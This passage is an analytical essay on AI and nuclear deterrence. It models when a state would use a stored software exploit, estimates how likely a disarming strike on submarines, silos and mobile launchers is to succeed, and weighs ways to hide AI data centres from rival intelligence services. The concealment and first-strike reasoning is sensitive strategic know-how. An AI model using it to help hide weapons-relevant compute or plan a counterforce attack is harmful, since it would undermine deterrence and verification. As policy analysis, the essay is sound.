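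American experience supports this argument. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2018 that, between 2012 and 2017, Pentagon testers found serious cyber vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapon systems under development that they tested, often using fairly simple tools. More recently, Mythos found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The curl result is more encouraging because it suggests that repeated audits can remove most of the flaws current tools can find. But the next model may find more, and B cannot know in advance how many.

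A software flaw would not necessarily let an attacker disable B's arsenal. The flaw may sit in a part that no attacker can reach, or a second system of a different design may take over when the first fails. B can also reduce its risk through regular fail-safe reviews, which look for ways nuclear systems could fail or be misused, but it still cannot honestly tell its leaders that a successful attack is impossible.

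### When to use a stored exploit

If A has a working exploit, it must decide whether to use it now or save it. Axelrod and Iliev analyse this choice with a simple model. The holder has one "resource", their word for a means of exploiting a particular weakness, and decides each year whether to use it. It knows this year's stakes, but only the probability of each level of stakes in later years.

Four quantities determine the choice:

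- V is the expected value of owning the resource.
- w is the discount on future gains. With w = 0.9, a gain next year is worth 90 per cent of the same gain today.
- P, for persistence, is the probability that the resource will still work next year if the holder does not use it.
- S, for stealth, is the probability that it will still work next year if the holder does use it.

If A uses the resource now, it gains the present stake, plus a chance S of still having the resource next year. This is worth the stake + wSV. If A waits, it gains nothing now but has a better chance, P, of keeping the resource, which is worth wPV. Using it is better when

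stake > wV(P − S).

The right-hand side is the future value that A gives up by using the resource today. If using the resource hardly affects its chances of survival, P − S is small and A can use it for minor purposes. If using it would almost certainly destroy a resource that would otherwise last, A should save it for something important.

Suppose each year's stake is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6, with w = 0.9, P = 0.8 and S = 0.4, and A uses the resource only when the stake is 3 or more. This happens in four years out of six, and the average stake in those years is 4.5, so the expected gain in a year when A still has the resource is 3. V is this gain divided by 1 − wP + (4/6)w(P − S), or 3/0.52, which is about 5.8. The cut-off is then 0.9 × 5.8 × 0.4, or about 2.1. A should therefore pass up stakes of 1 and 2 and act on anything higher, which matches the rule assumed at the start.

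Now suppose B gets better at finding and fixing its own flaws, so that P falls to 0.5 while S stays at 0.4. V is then about 5.5, and the cut-off is only about 0.5. Even the lowest stake is above this, so A should use the resource at once. B is now too likely to fix the flaw while A waits for the delay to be worth the lost opportunity.

| Persistence (P) | Stealth (S) | Lowest stake at which A acts | Value (V) |
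|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 3 | 5.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 2 | 3.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 1 | 9.5 |

AI-aided patching could therefore shorten the time A can keep an exploit secret and lead A to use it sooner. Axelrod and Iliev predicted that the growing market in zero-day exploits would have a similar effect, because more searching leads to more rediscovery. Each exploit then lasts for less time, and its owner has less reason to wait. AI can also help B notice intruders, which gives A more reason to wait. In the table, when P is 0.5, cutting S from 0.4 to 0.1 makes A pass up the lowest stake again, because A is now much more likely to lose the exploit by using it.

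The paper's historical cases illustrate the model better than they test it. Stuxnet fits the model because its makers used it quickly in what they considered an urgent situation. But Axelrod and Iliev infer its low persistence from its need for four zero-days, and nobody outside the operation knows what its makers expected. The two explain the early use of Chinese espionage tools by suggesting that China may have expected them to have a short life, which comes close to circular reasoning.

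Stuxnet exploited several flaws, and other attacks on complex defences may also need more than one. If an attack needs four flaws, and each has an independent 94 per cent chance of surviving the year, the chance that all four survive is about 78 per cent. If each has an 80 per cent chance, the figure drops to 41 per cent. An attack that depends on several flaws can therefore become unreliable long before any particular flaw is likely to disappear, unless A can quickly find replacements.

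### How long do secret flaws last?

The available measurements predate the models of 2026 and mostly come from a time when people searched for flaws without AI. Axelrod and Iliev cite research in which zero-day attacks lasted 312 days on average before discovery. They also cite a finding that, over three years, someone else independently found only 3 to 5 per cent of flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers. The owner of such a flaw could have expected P, the probability that an unused flaw will still be usable in the next period, to be close to 1.

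Later estimates of how often outsiders find the same flaws varied. Ablon and Bogart, in the RAND Corporation's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), studied more than 200 exploits and found that they lasted 6.9 years on average and that outsiders discovered about 6 per cent of the flaws each year. Herr, Schneier and Morris, in *Taking Stock* (2017), used a larger set of publicly reported flaws and estimated that 15 to 20 per cent were rediscovered within a year. The RAND sample is closer to a real stockpile, but it probably came from a single source, so other stockpiles may differ.

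If rediscovery were the only risk, these later figures would put P between about 0.8 and 0.94. In the worked example with S = 0.4, P must fall below about 0.6 before A has reason to use its exploit however low the stakes. That means a 40 per cent chance of losing the flaw each year, at least twice the rate in the older studies. The historical rates therefore favour waiting, and AI would have to raise them substantially to make immediate use the better choice.

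AI may be shrinking secret stockpiles of software flaws by helping defenders find and fix them. While testing the AI model Mythos, the makers of Firefox found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier model had helped them find two versions before. Epoch AI found that reports of serious flaws from 21 notable organisations in May 2026 were 262 per cent above the 2025 baseline. A state with a stockpile of Firefox exploits may have lost some of them that spring. How many it lost depends on how many flaws remain, which nobody knows. If there are thousands, 271 repairs might leave most of the stockpile intact. Intelligence agencies could compare their stockpiles with the published repairs, but they are unlikely to publish the results.

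Flaws can also remain unpatched after they are found. By late May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic says this is partly because many reports were recent and its count may miss some patches, but it also says that maintainers have too little time and that some asked it to report flaws more slowly. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

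Users then have to install the patch. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, warn that a patch can guide attackers to the flaw while many devices remain unprotected. This is especially dangerous for military networks that use civilian software and are slow to install updates. A's exploit could therefore still work after the flaw becomes public. For a while, public patches might even help A by revealing flaws in B's network that A had not found.

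Who benefits also depends on who has the models. The Glasswing partners can repair their software early, whereas a rival state without access may have to wait. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. That month the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, and the company responded by disabling those models for all customers. If A has such a model and B does not, A can search for flaws in any of B's software it can obtain, while B's review is slower. A's advantage might last less than a year, but B could be slow to repair the flaws A found in that time.

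### Warning systems in peacetime

In the worked example, the stakes are always at least 1, but for A's method of delaying B's warning reports, they are zero in most years. A would gain nothing by using the method in peacetime and might lose it. As long as use makes the exploit less likely to survive, so that P is greater than S, the cut-off is above zero and A should wait rather than sabotage B's radars in peacetime, even if patching gets faster. Faster patching would matter in a crisis, when the stakes are high and A may think it could lose access within weeks. That would affect how both sides bargain.

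Early use is a greater danger with tools that are also useful in peacetime. The same access that could delay a warning might also let A read B's military messages year after year. If A expects B to fix the flaw soon, it has a reason to start reading now. B might then discover the intrusion and be unable to tell whether A was spying or preparing an attack.

A steady supply of new exploits would also make A less willing to wait. Suppose that whenever A loses an exploit, its AI system has an even chance of finding a replacement within the year. In the first row of the table, this raises A's chance of having a working exploit next year from 0.8 to 0.9 if it waits and from 0.4 to 0.7 if it acts. The gap between waiting and acting shrinks by half, so A acts at a stake of 2 instead of 3.

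Years without an attack should still not reassure B, because an attacker may be saving a good exploit for when the stakes are much higher, as Axelrod and Iliev warn.

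## Could a state secretly learn to find and destroy an opponent's nuclear forces?

A hidden exploit in B's warning network would only give A some time. To disarm B, A would have to destroy almost every weapon B could fire back in that time. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, gives six requirements for a successful counterforce strike. The attacker must suppress launch on warning, destroy the submarines, destroy the mobile launchers, destroy the silos, stop the missiles that survive, and overcome the nuclear taboo, leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons at all. Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that cheap AI labour could enable a state with a large AI lead to carry out such a strike by the mid-2030s.

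A can do some of this work on its own computers, but the rest involves objects that B can watch.

| Requirement | What A could hide | What A would have to build or move in view |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress launch on warning | Software exploits, plans for jamming | Bombers getting ready, extra submarines leaving port |
| Destroy submarines | Signal processing, analysis of data it already collects | Radar and laser satellites, fleets of underwater drones |
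| Destroy mobile launchers | Image analysis | A dense constellation of radar satellites |
| Destroy silos | Guidance software | Missile test flights |
| Stop surviving missiles | Software that tells warheads from decoys | Thousands of interceptors on the ground and in orbit |
| Overcome the nuclear taboo | Its leaders' intentions | Nothing |

### Reaching the silos before B can launch

Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* argues that a surprise attack in peacetime would be the easiest to carry out. In peacetime, a state such as Russia or China keeps its bombers at airfields, its mobile launchers in garrisons and most of its submarines in port. The attacker knows where all of these are, so it only has to find the few submarines at sea.

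A's submarines could fire from near B's coast on depressed trajectories, which are flatter and quicker than normal missile paths. The missiles could arrive in about 10 minutes, whereas land-based missiles take almost 30. Pimpale considers this the most mature part of a first strike and the least dependent on AI, but he thinks A would struggle to cut off silos that receive orders through many buried cables.

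Pimpale draws on a 2006 study in which the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press worked out how the United States might disarm Russia. They counted 799 targets and estimated that destroying them would take 2,890 warheads. They also doubted that Russian leaders could assess a warning and respond in less than 15 minutes. In their plan, some American submarines stay at sea past their return date while others leave on schedule, so Russia notices only a few late boats. Pimpale doubts that the bombers in the plan could get ready unnoticed, because Russia has imaging satellites. The preparations would also take months, and one leak could prompt Russia to send its launchers and submarines out of their bases. China, with about 600 warheads, could not attempt an attack of this size today.

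A might also put a weapon in full view but hide its purpose. Pimpale imagines a "space data center" that secretly carries nuclear warheads and releases them over B with almost no warning. The idea is purely speculative, and such a weapon would violate the Outer Space Treaty, which bans weapons of mass destruction in orbit.

The silos don't move, but A needs almost a direct hit to destroy one. Lieber and Press argued in 2017 that missiles had become far more accurate since the Cold War. By their figures, as Pimpale reports them, many countries have short- and medium-range missiles that land within 50 metres of the target half the time, although no intercontinental missile in service is that accurate. At 50 metres, a 5-kiloton warhead could destroy a hardened silo, and at 10 to 15 metres a 0.3-kiloton warhead would be enough. AI could help A improve accuracy because guidance depends heavily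 on software, which A could write in secret.

Smaller warheads would also kill fewer civilians, which Pimpale thinks would weaken the nuclear taboo. A 1986 study estimated that fallout from half-megaton attacks on American silos would kill 2.2 to 14.9 million people. Pimpale expects 0.3-kiloton warheads to kill tens of thousands, but he bases that figure on damage around the silos. The 1986 study expected attacks on bomber bases, which are closer to cities, to kill another 4.2 to 6.7 million people immediately. Smaller warheads would reduce that number too, but Pimpale does not estimate by how much.

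### Finding submarines at sea

Seawater blocks almost all radio and radar waves, so navies mostly have to listen for submarines. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide underwater, Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours. He thinks AI could most plausibly help find them by combining faint signals from many different sensors.

Suppose A divides a stretch of ocean into a million squares, six of which contain a submarine. A sensor that wrongly flags one empty square in a thousand will give about 1,000 false alarms, far too many for A to attack. If A acts only where a second sensor with unrelated errors flags the same square, about one false alarm remains. But if each sensor detects a real submarine half of the time, both will detect it a quarter of the time, and A will miss most of the boats. An AI system could do better by combining weak evidence from many sensors over several days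 instead of reducing each reading to a yes or no, but it could not recover a signal that no sensor picked up.

Every type of sensor has physical limits.

| Method | What it detects | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Passive sonar | Noise from the submarine | The ocean's own noise covers a quiet boat |
| Active sonar | Echoes of sound that the searcher sends out | A range of perhaps 50 to 100 km, and the sound gives away the searcher |
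| Magnetic sensors | The metal hull | The signal falls with the cube of distance |
| Satellite radar | The wake at the surface | Deep or slow submarines leave little wake, and sea ice hides it |
| Satellite lasers | Light that the hull reflects | Cloud, sea ice, and depths below about 200 metres |

Magnetic detection is especially limited in range because the signal weakens with the cube of distance. Pimpale cites a Chinese magnetic detector from 2017 that could reportedly find a submarine 6 km away. To reach 60 km, it would have to be a thousand times more sensitive. At 6 km, each detector covers about 113 square kilometres, so a state would need roughly 230,000 of them to watch ten million square miles of ocean. Winter-Levy puts the whole search area at tens of millions of square miles.

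Researchers have shown that satellite radar can detect the wake of a moving submarine under certain conditions. Nobody has publicly shown that a state can follow all of a rival's modern missile submarines at once, and Pimpale accepts that no state can plausibly do so today. He quotes a retired American naval intelligence officer as saying in 2018 that the United States could not count on finding China's missile submarines when a crisis began, even though these are noisier than Russia's. The United States succeeded against Soviet submarines in the Cold War in large part because the boats were louder and had to use narrow passages.

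A could keep its analysis software secret, but it would probably need new sensors as well. Pimpale suggests the United States might secretly adapt Starlink, SpaceX's network of communications satellites, to pick up radar echoes. The current satellites cannot send out strong enough radar pulses, so the United States would have to add that ability to later ones or produce the pulses some other way. Satellites that scan the ocean with lasers would be harder to explain, because their main use would be finding submarines. Underwater drones could follow a submarine once A had found it, but they need better autonomy and a quiet power source that lasts for long patrols. B could also expose a pursuer by leading it past friendly ships or sensors, a tactic the Soviets called "delousing".

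B can also make its submarines harder to find by sending them deeper, moving them more slowly, or playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, which concludes that missile submarines will probably remain reliable for at least another 20 years. Pimpale replies that Stefanick may be right about technology in general, but that AI could put one side many years ahead of the other. He estimates that a state with a large enough lead could build a surveillance system in 2 to 4 years, while a new submarine would take at least 5 to 7 years even if AI did most of the design.

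In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) use a hypothetical to illustrate how far undersea sensing could outpace submarine building. In their scenario, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster by 2030, so the field makes a century's worth of progress by 2040. The last of the twelve new Columbia-class submarines would not yet have deployed, but sensing would already be fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of that submarine's life.

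The example is hypothetical and leaves out any progress in hiding submarines. It also assumes a tenfold acceleration, which would be hard to achieve. Pimpale notes that AI stops speeding up research once people cannot run experiments fast enough. If sea trials and construction take up half of a project's time and AI cannot shorten them, AI can at most double the project's speed. For a tenfold speedup, AI would have to eliminate nearly all of the other work, and the trials and construction could take up no more than a tenth of the original time.

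### Finding mobile launchers

Mobile launchers are easier to find than submarines because they are large trucks that drive in the open. Satellite radar works at night and through cloud, and commercial satellites can already image moving objects of that size. Keeping track of a launcher between satellite passes is harder. Pimpale puts the current gap at about 30 minutes. In that time, a launcher travelling at 50 km an hour could move up to 25 km in any direction, leaving an area of almost 2,000 square kilometres to search. If A cut the gap to 3 minutes, the area would shrink to about 20 square kilometres.

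This affects how many weapons A needs. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, explains in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that the United States might need two or three nuclear weapons to be sure of destroying a launcher in a forest if its information is slightly outdated. AI could reduce that number by sorting images faster than human analysts can. Winter-Levy considers this a proven use of AI, and intelligence agencies have plenty of training material because China displays its launchers at parades.

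The satellites are the visible part of such a capability. The United States plans to launch the first of a new constellation for tracking moving ground targets in 2028, and Pimpale believes that either the United States or China could build continuous coverage without any AI advantage. The opponent would see the constellation and respond. It could cover roads with metal mesh to block radar and opaque fabric to block cameras, build decoys, or choose routes through deep valleys. Much of this would take only months, and none of it requires advanced AI.

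A would therefore benefit most from a tracking ability that B had not noticed, because B's launchers would be exposed until B covered the roads. Pimpale also describes satellites that could detect a launcher's exhaust through the mesh. Satellites can already measure gases from industrial sites, but detecting one truck's exhaust would require much more sensitive equipment.

This matters less if the launchers are in their garrisons when A attacks. But if B becomes suspicious and sends them out, A has to find every launcher when B is trying hardest to hide them.

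### Stopping the missiles that survive

State A's attack would probably miss some of its opponent's nuclear forces, and a single missile submarine can carry 100 warheads or more. Pimpale thinks missile defence would make a first strike viable, since it could intercept a few surviving missiles.

Current missile defences are far from good enough. The American system has 44 interceptors, each with about a 55 per cent chance of stopping a warhead. If interceptors fail independently, firing four at each warhead would give the United States about a 96 per cent chance of stopping it. But the interceptors would run out after 11 warheads, and the chance of stopping all 11 would be only about 63 per cent.

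Pimpale proposes adding about 100,000 interceptors in orbit to hit missiles soon after launch. So many are needed because they circle the Earth, and only a few are close to a given launch site at any moment. He assumes that stopping one missile takes a network of 10,000, so stopping ten from the same submarine takes ten times as many. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on AI and deterrence, gives a figure of more than 1,600 orbiting interceptors to reliably destroy one North Korean missile, and many times more for a modern missile that climbs faster.

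Pimpale puts the total cost at about $20 billion, half for launches at $100 per kilogram and half for interceptors at $100,000 each. Neither price has been achieved yet. The same network would cost roughly $250 billion to $310 billion at the current launch price he cites and the inflation-adjusted cost of a similar 1980s interceptor design. Winter-Levy mentions a possible American system that would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

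The disagreement is over the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with what the other side must spend to neutralise it. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so defence is more expensive than attack. If AI lets one side build interceptors for $100,000 while the other side's missiles still cost $1 million, the ratio reverses.

However, that example needs a hundredfold drop in the price of interceptors, while Pimpale predicts a tenfold drop in the cost of military hardware. A tenfold drop would only make the two prices equal, and B could still add cheap decoys or several warheads to each missile.

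Even a tenfold drop in costs looks difficult on Pimpale's own evidence. He examined two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research and administration make up about half to two-thirds of spending. If AI made all of that work free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach a factor of ten, the remaining production costs would also have to fall by roughly 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale argues that many components are expensive mainly because of design and testing, such as a satellite sensor that sells for over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. He also admits that mass production relies on unwritten practical knowledge that AI may struggle to learn.

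Missile defence would be the hardest part of the plan to hide. Pimpale estimates that construction would take 3 to 5 years, and B would see it happening. B could use that time to build more missiles or develop weapons against the satellites. It could also prepare to deliver a nuclear weapon by underwater drone or smuggle one into A's territory, neither of which interceptors would stop.

### How sure could the attacker be?

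Without a large missile defence, A has to destroy almost all of B's nuclear forces. Suppose B has six submarines at sea and A has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, A has a 73.5 per cent chance (0.95⁶) of destroying all six, which leaves a 26.5 per cent chance that at least one survives. If A's chance against each submarine rises to 99 per cent, the chance of a survivor falls to 5.9 per cent. To reduce it to 1 per cent, A would need a success rate of about 99.8 per cent against each submarine.

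B can make this harder without understanding A's method. If A has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each submarine, B can reduce A's chance of destroying all of them from 73.5 to 63 per cent by sending three more to sea. But if B keeps only one submarine at sea, A's chance is 95 per cent, so a secret tracking method threatens small fleets most.

The outcomes may not be independent, though. If A finds submarines by one secret method, the method may work against all of them because they share the same design, or fail against all of them because of a single flaw. Suppose there is a 96 per cent chance that the method works. If it does, A destroys each boat with a probability of 99 per cent, and if it doesn't, A destroys none. A's chance of destroying any one boat is still about 95 per cent, but A is more likely to destroy the whole fleet, and also more likely to destroy none of it, than if the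 outcomes were independent.

| Result | Each boat's fate is independent | Every attack relies on one method |
|---|---|---|
| A destroys all six | 73.5% | 90.4% |
| At least one survives | 26.5% | 9.6% |
| All six survive | 1 in 64 million | 4% |

Relying on one method makes complete success more likely, which could tempt A to attack, but it also creates a 4 per cent chance that B's whole submarine force survives and retaliates. A could reduce this risk by using several unrelated methods, but it would then have more secrets to keep and more equipment to hide.

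A can test parts of its plan by looking for its own submarines, or by checking whether B's boats return to port when A's tracking data suggests they should. But it cannot practise destroying every submarine, launcher and silo within minutes, because the only full test would be the war itself. Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider this one of the main reasons AI probably won't end nuclear deterrence. The 4 per cent in the example is invented, and A would have no good way to measure the real number.

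B may also be deceiving A. Lalwani cites RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that AI could improve military deception as well as surveillance. If B discovered A's tracking method, it could keep quiet and put decoys where A expected to find submarines. A's secrecy would make the deception harder to detect, since few outside experts could examine the method.

### How much retaliation would A accept?

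Whether a few surviving weapons are enough to deter A is a political question. Winter-Levy describes two schools of thought. Most academic specialists think that destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the remaining 10 per cent could still devastate the United States. The "damage limitation" school, which has long influenced American policy, sees a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. Rodriguez, who conducted the 80,000 Hours interview, writes in her summary that even a 95 per cent effective first strike would leave the stakes unchanged, but during the interview she found it plausible that a leader would think very differently about facing 5 weapons instead of 300.

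History partly supports the sceptics. The United States had nuclear weapons for several years before the Soviet Union did and never used them to disarm it. Winter-Levy argues that this was partly because leaders believed the public would not tolerate such an attack. Pimpale answers that more accurate weapons would make an attack less deadly and so easier to contemplate. That may weaken the objection about public opinion, but leaders would still be risking their own cities on an untried plan.

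*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes a position between these two. It argues that a large technological lead could make a disarming strike possible, but that success would be too uncertain to justify the risk. It considers American success against China unlikely because China has its own AI industry and can keep improving its forces. Russia has a large arsenal, but the essay argues that without competitive AI, it could gradually lose the ability to keep up. On this view, a nuclear arsenal gives a state time, but that time is of little use if the state cannot develop or obtain advanced AI.

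Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very rapid AI progress could outrun B's countermeasures and leave B exposed for a while, especially if A's breakthrough needed no new hardware that B could see. They add that A's armed forces would also need time to test a new method, rewrite their plans and train people to use it.

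## What could a rival's intelligence services detect from outside?

State A would probably need months or years to turn an AI breakthrough into a method its armed forces could use, and State B's intelligence services might notice signs of this work in that time. B cannot inspect A's sites unless an agreement allows it, but it can use its national technical means, read what A and its suppliers publish, recruit spies, or break into A's networks.

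| Trace of A's work | What B could see from outside | What B would need spies or intrusion to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | Published sales figures | Who ended up with the chips |
| Construction | Large buildings and cooling plants | What an ordinary-looking factory contains |
| Electricity and heat | Heat from a large site | Electricity records and meter readings |
| Staff movements | Job advertisements, researchers who stop publishing | What the staff are working on |
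| Network traffic | Some radio and satellite links | Traffic in cables, and what it contains |
| Field tests | Missile flights, ships that keep turning up near B's submarines | Tests of an exploit on a replica |
| Deployment | New satellites, drones and interceptors | New software on old equipment |

### Chips and buildings

A rival could start by tracing chip purchases, because few companies can make AI chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only three firms make the fast memory that goes with them (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). *How to Catch a GPU*, the paper that describes this supply chain, reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, but that about a million chips might remain unaccounted for, which they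 treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

The limit is not very reassuring, because B cannot use chip counts to rule out even a hidden site as large as the largest AI data centre in operation. Researchers often measure compute in units of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, and a million H100s would need at least 1,000 megawatts (MW) of power. The largest data centre, xAI's Colossus 2, had a capacity of about 946 MW in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. A's military could also use chips that a company had bought openly.

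Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, still consider tracking chips more promising than searching for secret data centres, but they are writing about governments that have agreed to monitoring. If B acts alone, it has to use sales records and informants to work out where the chips went, while smugglers try to mislead it.

B can watch construction by satellite. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes satellite images as an independent check on public lists of data centres, which can be incomplete or inaccurate. Data centres stand out mainly because of their cooling equipment, which is less distinctive at smaller sites.

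| Size in H100s | Power | What a satellite could see |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 to 200 MW | A very large cooling plant |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers beside a fairly small building |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 MW. They rely on a single image classifier, which recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed the four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but none of these figures allow for deliberate hiding. If A tries to conceal its sites, Koopmanschap and Barten think B cannot rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although the upper end would be difficult to hide.

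### Underwater, underground or in a factory

A could try to hide a data centre on the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines a site with 100,000 H100s that draws 150 to 200 MW. Once it is running, B would struggle to find it. Even a weak current of 0.17 metres per second would keep the warming at the surface below about 0.3°C, within the sea's natural variation. An underwater microphone would have to be within about 5 to 20 km to pick up the hum of the site's transformers. That usually means entering A's territorial waters, and ships' generators and wind farms hum at the same frequency.

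Building and repairing the site would be much harder to hide. Perhaps only 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the power cable, and B can track them. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected failures interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a site with 100,000 would have one about every half hour. A technician on land can often fix the problem by cleaning or reconnecting a cable, but underwater, A would need either a lot of spare equipment or regular visits by ship.

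Teague and colleagues therefore think A would do better with a mine or an ordinary industrial building, where deliveries and staff attract little attention. A could generate its own electricity and disguise the digging as mining or civil engineering. These sites might be easier to detect once running, but B would be less likely to notice their construction.

### Electricity, people and network traffic

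Data centres use a lot of electricity at a steady rate, day and night. B might recognise this pattern in a power company's records, but it would have to steal them. Other users, including cryptocurrency mines, have similar patterns. The US government has identified 137 such mines in the United States. The number of candidates rises quickly as B looks for smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

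B could learn more from a power meter at the site. When many chips train a model together, they tend to repeat the same cycle, so the site's power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a meter outside the operator's control and finds that it could detect this rhythm, and that hiding the rhythm would be expensive. The meter would also flag other equipment with a similar cycle. B would need an agent to attach the meter, or access to one already there, and even a correct reading would not show what the model was for.

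Insiders might tell B what the model is for. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowers to be effective and useful for checking many kinds of claim. B can also recruit spies without A's permission, though a smaller project employs fewer people who could talk. Some clues are public. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) mentions suppliers' statements, news reports and social media posts, mainly as clues to hidden data centres. B might also notice that several specialists in underwater sound have joined an AI company and stopped publishing. That would suggest military work, but they could be studying whale song or working on a commercial secret.

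A could spread the training over many small sites instead of building one large one. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run. But the sites would have to keep exchanging updates to the model, which takes far more data than sending text to users. A's activity would therefore be harder to detect by satellite, but its cables would carry more traffic. If B tapped the cables, encryption would hide the content, but B could still measure how much data passed between the sites and when.

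Field tests and deployment are easiest to see when A needs new hardware, such as radar satellites. B's navy might also notice that A's ships keep appearing near its submarines. But A can install better analysis software on satellites and ships that B has watched for years.

### A visible data centre with an unknown purpose

B may find a data centre but not learn who is using it. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that, even with a perfect analysis of a site, "we may still be in the dark about who uses it". The same chips can answer customers' questions in the morning and search B's radar software for flaws in the afternoon.

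A also needs far less compute to run a finished model than to train it. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token, a word or piece of a word. Generating a token takes about two calculations per parameter. Suppose A trains a model on 15 trillion tokens, using 16,000 chips for 100 days. A's military then has the model generate 10 billion tokens while it looks for flaws in B's software. The search takes

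(2 × 10 billion) / (6 × 15 trillion) = 1/4,500

of the training compute, or about 360 days of work for one chip. Chips often work less efficiently when they generate text, but even if the search took ten times as long, 100 chips could finish it in about five weeks. They would fit in the 12-metre container.

Some searches would need far more compute, because models can solve some difficult problems only by reasoning about them at length. If A's search took a thousand times as many tokens, it would use about a fifth of the training compute, even without the loss of efficiency. A would then want a large site, but it could temporarily use one that B already knows about.

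### Could AI make discoveries that outsiders cannot see?

In OpenAI's paper on AI and international security, Pruet and colleagues ask whether AI will enable significant scientific discovery in a data centre "with minimal observability". They list this as an open technical question because the answer affects how easily one state could surprise another. They observe that science has always depended on people, which limited its speed and let outsiders see some of what was happening. A weapons programme with 5,000 scientists has to recruit, house and pay them, and some of them may talk. If AI did most of the work, a rival's intelligence services would lose many of these clues.

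However, AI can remove the need for physical work only in some fields. A new magnetic sensor for finding submarines would still need materials, a laboratory and trials at sea, even if an AI system designed it.

The paper also discusses whether AI will shorten the time states can keep secrets. It distinguishes social secrets, such as what ministers said about war plans, from technological secrets about the physical world, such as an algorithm or a trick in weapon design. AI might expose a social secret by predicting how people behave. Anne Neuberger, a former White House cyber official, told Pruet and colleagues that enemies could find American forces through patterns in their operations. A clever enough person or AI system could discover a technological secret independently.

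Public-key cryptography lets people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, discovered it and kept it secret for years before outside researchers, without the help of a leak, worked it out and published it. With good enough AI systems, outsiders might have needed much less time.

Pruet and colleagues think AI could make discoveries harder to observe but also make secrets shorter-lived. State A could find a flaw in State B's warning network without B noticing, and B's own AI could find the same flaw three months later. B would then know the technological secret, which is the flaw itself, but not the social secret, which is that A knew about the flaw and planned to use it.

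B might also learn about a secret programme too late to help much with its defence. States can store encrypted messages today in the hope of decrypting them once they have better mathematics or a quantum computer. If B records A's military traffic, it might read about the programme ten years after A started it.

### What aircraft found in 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon in Kazakhstan in 1949 and did not announce it. British and American weather aircraft picked up radioactive particles on paper filters in the following days and weeks, according to an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point. Some senior officials in Washington still doubted that the American monopoly had ended until further intelligence convinced them.

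The article argues that there will probably be no equivalent of these filters when a state first deploys an AI system that surpasses people in every intellectual field. B would have the same difficulty detecting the much narrower systems A might use against it. A nuclear explosion releases particles that cross borders and have few other possible sources. A model that finds a software flaw uses electricity, gives off heat and produces a file, and B could learn something specific only from the file.

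The 1949 case also shows that even a very good method can detect a weapon late. The filters detected the Soviet bomb only after it had exploded, and gave no warning during the years of work before that. The Modern War Institute article mentions two later cases, the launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957 and the efficient models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. In both, outsiders were surprised by how far the developer had come when it revealed its success.

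### Will concealment improve faster than detection?

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, model the race between states that secretly try to acquire nuclear weapons and those that try to detect them. They compare technologies that help a state acquire the weapons, including AI and 3D printing, with technologies that help others detect the effort, such as better satellites and automated analysis of trade records. They stress that the model is for comparing scenarios, not for predicting the future.

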